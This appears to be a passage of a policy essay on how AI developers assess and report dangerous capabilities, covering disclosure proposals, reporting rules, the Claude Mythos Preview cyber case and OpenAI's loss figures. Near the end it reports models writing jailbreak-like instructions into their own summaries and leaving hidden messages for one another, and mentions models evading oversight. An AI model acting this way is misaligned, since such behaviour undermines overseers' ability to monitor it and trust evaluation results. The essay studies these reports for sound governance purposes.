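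Developers also judge their own models. At OpenAI, the group that recommends safeguards consists of the company's leaders. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, was mainly concerned with false negatives, where a company rates a dangerous model too low and so protects it too weakly. She examined the first version of Anthropic's policy and found that a company could make this mistake by considering too few kinds of threat, or by testing each model alone when several together could do more harm.

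The decision rule shows why this worry is reasonable even when the company is honest. A developer bears most of the harm from a false alarm, in delays and annoyed customers, while other people bear most of the harm from a miss. Suppose a miss harms society 20 times as much as a false alarm, and the company bears all the harm from a false alarm but only a tenth of the harm from a miss. A miss is then only twice as bad for the company as a false alarm, so the company's cut-off for acting is a probability of 33% instead of 5%. It would therefore act too late even if its evaluators estimated the probability perfectly.

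Kasirzadeh suggests making a company's financial obligations depend on how accurately it classifies its models, which would move its cut-off closer to society's. She also proposes oversight panels with varied expertise and, for the most dangerous levels, a precautionary approach in which the developer has to show that a model is safe. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave their own models the more restrictive classification, at some disadvantage to themselves. But these decisions don't show that companies would be equally frank about a capability with no commercial appeal, because a warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises how capable it is.

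Companies also write their own thresholds, and can change them when a model gets close. Kasirzadeh pointed out that the first version of Anthropic's policy left its higher levels undefined, which could allow them to keep changing. OpenAI's policy once had a "medium" risk level, which its o1-preview model reached, but the second version has only High and Critical thresholds.

Some changes to thresholds are improvements. Early thresholds were written before anyone had seen the models they described, and a company that could never revise them would have to follow wording it knew to be poor. OpenAI kept the same two conditions for Astra in August and September, even though meeting them was expensive. Still, outsiders can rarely tell whether a company changed a threshold to correct it or to avoid its requirements. A company could make this easier by judging any model already in training against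 both the old and new wording, and publishing both results.

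## What reporting systems require and what they receive

Restricting a dangerous model reduces the risk from that model, but other developers may soon have models with the same capabilities. The people whose systems are at risk need to hear about those capabilities before then. Researchers, legislators and companies have proposed or set up several ways to tell them, which differ in what triggers the duty to report.

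### From finders to defenders

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a process in the United States for disclosing dual-use capabilities, which can seriously harm public safety or security and may also serve defence. The process is modelled on cybersecurity, where someone who finds a flaw in a product usually tells its maker privately and publishes only after the maker has had time to fix it.

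The process starts with a finder, who could be a developer, a hired evaluator, an independent researcher or a government tester. The finder sends evidence to a coordinator, an office that sorts the reports and passes the important ones to defenders, the agencies and companies that can reduce the harm. In the invented company, the engineer would be the finder. The coordinator would send her report on mismatches to the federal cybersecurity agency, which could warn the owners of the filters and servers.

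A warning about a new capability helps defenders only while attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. Neither condition lasts, because people leak information, thieves may copy a model's weights, and other developers catch up. Reports therefore have to reach defenders privately and quickly. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) gives this as the reason to report capabilities as well as incidents. A capability report may help prevent an incident that would otherwise be reported only after it had happened.

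The longer paper found four gaps in the American arrangements of 2024. Evaluation was weak, and people did not agree on which capabilities were dangerous. Those who found such capabilities had reasons not to report them, such as the fear of leaks or prosecution. No office had both the job of coordinating reports and the resources to do it. For some risks, such as a model that evades human control, no agency was clearly responsible for defence.

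Most of the recommendations address the last three gaps. For the first, the paper recommends more money for government testing but otherwise takes evaluation methods as given. That limits how much a better reporting channel can achieve. Suppose a company's tests reveal 30% of new dangerous capabilities, its staff accept 70% of those findings, and it reports half of those they accept. About 10% of the capabilities then reach the coordinator. If the company reported every finding its staff accepted, the figure would rise to only 21%.

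### Too many reports and too few

The paper takes its definition of a dual-use capability from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023. The definition covers high performance at tasks that pose "a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health. Its examples include "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" for non-experts to make biological weapons, and enabling "powerful offensive cyber operations". It doesn't specify how much lowering is substantial or which operations are powerful. The interviewees complained about this kind of vagueness.

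A simple calculation shows how such vagueness can cause both over-reporting and under-reporting. Let m be the probability that officials would later judge a finding reportable. Let F be the company's loss if it fails to report a finding that was reportable, and E its loss if it reports one that wasn't and so exposes trade secrets without legal protection. The company does better to report when

mF > (1 − m)E

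which is the same as m > E/(E + F).

Suppose the engineer's lawyers think there is a 30% chance (m) that officials would count mismatches as a dual-use capability. If F is ten times E, the company should report anything with m above 9%, so it reports the mismatches. If E is ten times F, it should report only when m is above 91%, so it does not report them. Two companies with the same finding and the same definition can therefore make opposite decisions. A clearer definition would bring m close to 0 or 1, and the companies would then usually make the same decision.

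Legal protection for honest reports lowers E, so people report more doubtful cases, which someone has to read. Kraprayoon and colleagues estimate that an office with 15 staff and $8 million a year could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports annually. According to the longer paper, most of the important reports would probably come from five to ten companies that test their models about every three months. Ten companies each reporting on six areas of risk four times a year would submit 240 reports, and outside researchers and whistleblowers would add more.

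Suppose 10 of those 240 reports describe a serious capability, and a quick review forwards 90% of the serious reports and 10% of the others. Defenders then receive 9 serious reports and 23 others. If companies send 1,000 reports to protect themselves, including the same 10 serious ones, defenders receive 9 serious reports and 99 others.

To help with sorting, the paper recommends a shared scale based on one that the federal cybersecurity agency uses for software flaws. Staff rate each flaw on a few attributes, such as how easily an attacker could automate its use and how much it could harm the public. The ratings determine the response, which ranges from tracking the flaw to acting on it. This is more useful than a severity score alone because staff also learn what to do. But labels such as "high" can hide disagreement. The paper notes that one person might take "high" to mean about 10 expected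 deaths and another 1,000 or more, so users of the scale would first have to agree on rough magnitudes.

### Reporting evidence without a verdict

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests a lower threshold for reporting, under which a developer would not first have to conclude that its model has a capability. Developers would report "evidence" that a system can do things such as manipulate people or find software flaws, and "indications" that it can plan over long periods, along with test results and the underlying code and data. Governments, independent experts and other participating developers would receive this information. Details of how a developer trained the model would go only to governments, to protect the developer's trade secrets.

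Reporting results, not just verdicts, avoids some false disagreements. If the two teams that tested for mismatches had sent the coordinator only their verdicts, "cannot do this reliably" and "can", their reports would have seemed to conflict. With the results, the coordinator would have seen that both sets were consistent with a success rate of about 10% per attempt, and that the teams differed only in how many attempts they allowed.

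The coordinator could work this out only if the reports gave the number of attempts. The engineer's score of zero out of forty would be just as misleading if her report didn't mention that her harness couldn't run the programs. Kolt and colleagues say that reports on biological risks should include the test methods, the testers' skills, and details of harnesses and fine-tuning. Their list for cybersecurity includes evidence of particular skills and a report of the evaluations, but not these details. They matter at least as much in cyber evaluations, since a different harness can greatly change an agent's score.

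So developers can send evidence before anyone agrees on what it shows, but someone has to choose which of a company's many test results to send, and someone else has to sort what arrives. Kolt and colleagues say that the government bodies receiving reports need technical competence, good security, legal authority and independence, and that governments will have to build this combination. The disclosure paper acknowledges that the science of evaluation is not well established, so the coordinator's staff will have to make judgement calls.

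Reporting evidence therefore moves the judgement from the company to an official. This is usually an improvement, because the official has no model to sell and can compare reports from several companies. But the official may know much less about the model and have no way to run it again with a better harness. This matters less if the official only asks a second developer to run the same test, which takes little effort and needs little confidence in the evidence. It matters more if the official asks hospitals to replace their security filters, because that is expensive and they will reasonably want to know whether competent people agree that the danger is real.

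Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to report results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, which would reduce the evidence available. Legislators can counter this by requiring developers to run certain tests as well as report the results, but someone then has to specify the tests.

Officials also have to notice gradual change. Kraprayoon and colleagues say their initial system, like a fire alarm, would respond best to large jumps in capability, and they suggest moving to continuous monitoring as models become more dangerous. Suppose five successive models find 5%, 8%, 12%, 17% and 23% of the mismatches. No single increase looks alarming, but the last model finds more than four times as many as the first. If the company had to send the score for every new model, nobody would have to decide which increase was large enough to report.

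### Reports before and during training

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models before and during training, as appropriate. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) lists information the companies could share with governments or the public at that stage, including the planned dates and compute, the kinds of data, the expected level of capability, and who will test the model and for how long.

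An early date gives outside evaluators time to write tests, find specialists and reserve staff while the model is still in training. With a warning that the data includes many genetic sequences, they would also know to prepare biological tests.

Officials could check some of the figures against one another. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, do about 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so this much compute would be enough to train a model with 1.7 trillion parameters on 34 trillion tokens of text. If a company reports a tenth of that compute alongside these other figures, an official has good reason to ask why.

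Belfield would include the expected level of capability in this check, since scaling laws relate it to the other figures. This part of the check is weaker because the laws predict loss much better than they predict any particular skill. A company could report consistent figures without knowing whether its model will find mismatches. Belfield accepts that surprises happen, and he also wants companies to explain how they will monitor a model's capabilities during training. Those explanations may be more useful for early warning than the original forecast.

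### What sets off a report today

Executive Order 14110 required reports from companies training models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The main rules and agreements since then use several triggers for reporting.

| Rule or agreement | What sets off a report | Who receives it |
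|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or a serious incident | European Commission |
| EU code of practice | Release of a model in the EU, or a serious incident | The Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Release of a model, a regular date for risks from internal use, or a critical safety incident | The public for releases, the state's emergency office for the rest |
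| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident, or the need to report on risks from internal use | State regulators |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | A capability of concern, a threat or a vulnerability | Other member companies |

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, signed their voluntary agreement in 2025. It is the only arrangement in the table that makes a capability itself a trigger. The binding rules rely on compute, dates and incidents, which a developer can usually identify without first determining what its model can do.

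These reports still include information about capabilities. A company that signs the EU code must send the AI Office a report on a model before releasing it in the EU. The report must include the results of the company's evaluations and random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from those evaluations, so an official can see some of the evidence behind the company's conclusion. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a way to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements.

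The code also requires signatories to divide each severe risk into tiers, usually defined by capability, and to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. Past forecasts of this kind give little reason to trust a single date. But regular estimates would show officials when a company's expectations change, and after a few years they could check how often the forecasts were right.

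Each reporting trigger leaves some new capabilities unreported or reported too late. A compute threshold doesn't trigger a report when a new harness makes an existing model much more capable. A report at release comes too late for anyone who needed to know while the company was using the model internally, and an incident report may arrive after the harm has occurred.

Deadlines also work better for incidents than for capabilities, which often have no clear moment of discovery. California allows 15 days after a developer discovers a critical safety incident, and New York allows 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. With Astra, OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a finding. A deadline that ran from the finding would have started 25 days later, and would have given a slower company a reason to keep deliberating.

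The White House accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, doesn't close these gaps. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

Models that a company uses only internally were once largely outside such rules. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code all require developers to plan for risks from internal use and report on them. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend a new risk report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, so a substantial increase in capability would trigger a report.

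These duties mostly concern risks from the company's own use, such as a model evading its controls. A company could report that its staff were using a model safely, while outsiders still didn't know that the model could find flaws in their software.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

The success rate of Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave forecasters almost no trend from which to predict how good Mythos Preview would be at attacking software. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and almost never developed a working attack by itself. On one set of flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

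Anthropic was nevertheless looking for such skills, and found them by having the model search real software for flaws once its benchmarks had become too easy. Professional reviewers then checked 198 of the model's reports and gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. This is good evidence that the flaws were real, although Anthropic had hired the reviewers.

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. Maheshwari and colleagues note that it had by then been available inside the company for at least six weeks, which means since about 24 February or earlier. The public first heard of it in late March, when Fortune reported that Anthropic had accidentally left a draft announcement in a publicly accessible data store.

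At the announcement, Anthropic gave a group of large technology companies and other organisations access to the model so that they could start repairing their software, and said it had been discussing the model's abilities with American officials. It had also begun reporting the flaws to the people responsible for the affected software, but fewer than 1% had been patched. Anthropic therefore withheld most of the details and published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its findings. A fingerprint reveals nothing useful about a document, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can confirm that it existed when the fingerprint appeared.

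In an outside test, the UK AI Security Institute ran Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done even once. In later tests it did so in 6 of 10. The simulation had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so the results don't show that the model could successfully attack a well-protected company.

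Three successes in ten attempts show that the model could complete the simulation, but they give only a rough estimate of its success rate, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 65%. The later result isn't clear evidence of improvement, because a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time if the true success rate had stayed the same. Even if the rate did double, the model's reliability on each step may have improved only slightly. If all 32 steps are equally hard and independent, a 30% success rate requires the model to get each step right 96.3% of the time, and a 60% rate requires 98.4%.

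Critics doubted that Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit flaws was new, though few denied that it had the ability. One reason for doubt was that GPT-5.5 had similar benchmark scores. Another was a test in which the security company AISLE gave small, cheap models the pieces of code containing some of Anthropic's best examples. The models recognised many of the flaws, which shows that recognising a flaw in the right piece of code was not new. But picking out that code is much of the task, and Mythos Preview had searched whole programs. The dispute mattered more for Anthropic's reputation than for the software's owners, who had to repair the flaws either way.

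No American rule then in force required anyone to report the discovery itself. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. If summaries are due every 91 days and a model's six weeks of internal use before its announcement start at a random point in that cycle, there is a 54% chance that no summary falls due during those six weeks. Even if one had been due, it might have covered only the risks from Anthropic's own use of the model.

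In the 2024 proposal's terms, Anthropic was the finder and also did much of the coordinator's work, since it chose which defenders would get access. It could act quickly because it already knew the model and the flaws. But organisations it didn't choose had to wait for the public announcement or a patch, and no public office was responsible for deciding whether the choice was right.

### Publishing before the explanation

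In September 2026 OpenAI adopted a different approach for misaligned behaviour, which includes models acting without authorisation, coordinating with one another or evading oversight. Under the framework described in *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’* (Pearl, 2026), the company aims to publish reports sooner after it observes such behaviour, whether or not it has "fully explained or mitigated" it. OpenAI published six reports with the framework, covering the previous six months.

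In one case, an unreleased model that summarised its own work for later use wrote 27 summaries containing instructions like those people use to get round a model's restrictions. OpenAI saw no obvious reward for doing so. In another, models left each other messages in an internal software repository. OpenAI noted that such messages can improve the models' performance and undermine the assumption that test runs are independent. Evaluators rely on that assumption when they calculate how often a model succeeds, so a report of misbehaviour can also show that a capability estimate is wrong.

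OpenAI said that decisions about AI should draw on evidence that people outside the companies can examine, but it still chooses what to publish. *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (ABC News, 2026) quotes an industry analyst who called OpenAI's framework a step in the right direction but noted that it remains "internal and voluntary".

A similar rule could work for capabilities. Suppose the engineer's model finds 4 of the 40 mismatches, with one attempt at each and a harness that lets it run both programs. She could report that the same day, adding that she doesn't know how the model finds them or whether it could do so in other programs. Nobody would have to agree that the model "can find mismatches" before the report went out, and the deadline could run from the day of the test.

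A report of a new capability would need different handling from a report that a model lied in its notes. Attackers gain little from learning about the lie, but if they learn that a model can find mismatches, they know where to look. The engineer should send the capability report privately to defenders first and publish it later. The company could immediately publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the report, as Anthropic did with its findings, so that outsiders could later confirm when the company knew about the capability.

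The reports would also have to include failures. Misbehaviour is notable when it happens, so a collection of examples is useful even if nobody knows how common they are. To assess a capability, officials need to know how many attempts were made and under what conditions, as well as which ones succeeded. They also need the failures of earlier models to tell whether the skill is new. Quick reporting would not help with a skill that nobody had tested, unless the model happened to display it unasked.

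### OpenAI's measurements of progress

On 6 September, ten days before publishing the framework, OpenAI wrote that transparency about risks and incidents was "necessary, but not sufficient", because the public also needed to understand how the most capable systems were developing inside the companies. In November it published two sets of internal measurements. *Research acceleration* (2026) covered OpenAI's use of AI agents in research, including how its researchers divide their time, how much code they change and how many experiments they run.

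Four days later, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the pretraining losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He proposed that all developers use this measure to compare progress and inform shared safety standards. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity. He wrote that publishing the figures would help competitors but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

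Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the main figures:

| Loss on OpenAI's test set | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
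| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | Unknown |

These differences are larger than they look. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%. Over ten tokens, the model with the lower loss gives the correct text about ten times as much probability.

Pachocki stressed that nobody could have predicted that these abilities would appear at these levels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for many years, put it more strongly, writing, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Pachocki expects further capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, and said that OpenAI may not be testing for them. An official who received a report of this would know roughly when to be alert, but not what to look for.

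Comparisons between companies would be difficult. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code, and that other developers use different data and divide text into tokens differently. A common test set would help if developers kept it out of their training data, and they could report loss per character instead of per token.

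The measure also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. OpenAI made most of its progress between the two through further training and longer reasoning. An official who watched only this measure would have concluded that capabilities had barely improved.

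Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and stay within them until they can better understand and monitor their models. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that companies had not agreed to this, and that the range from 0.68 to 0.70 was an extrapolation, not the limit he proposed. A limit on loss would have a practical advantage over a capability threshold, because developers who had agreed on a test set could check during training whether a model had reached the limit, before anyone knew what it could do.
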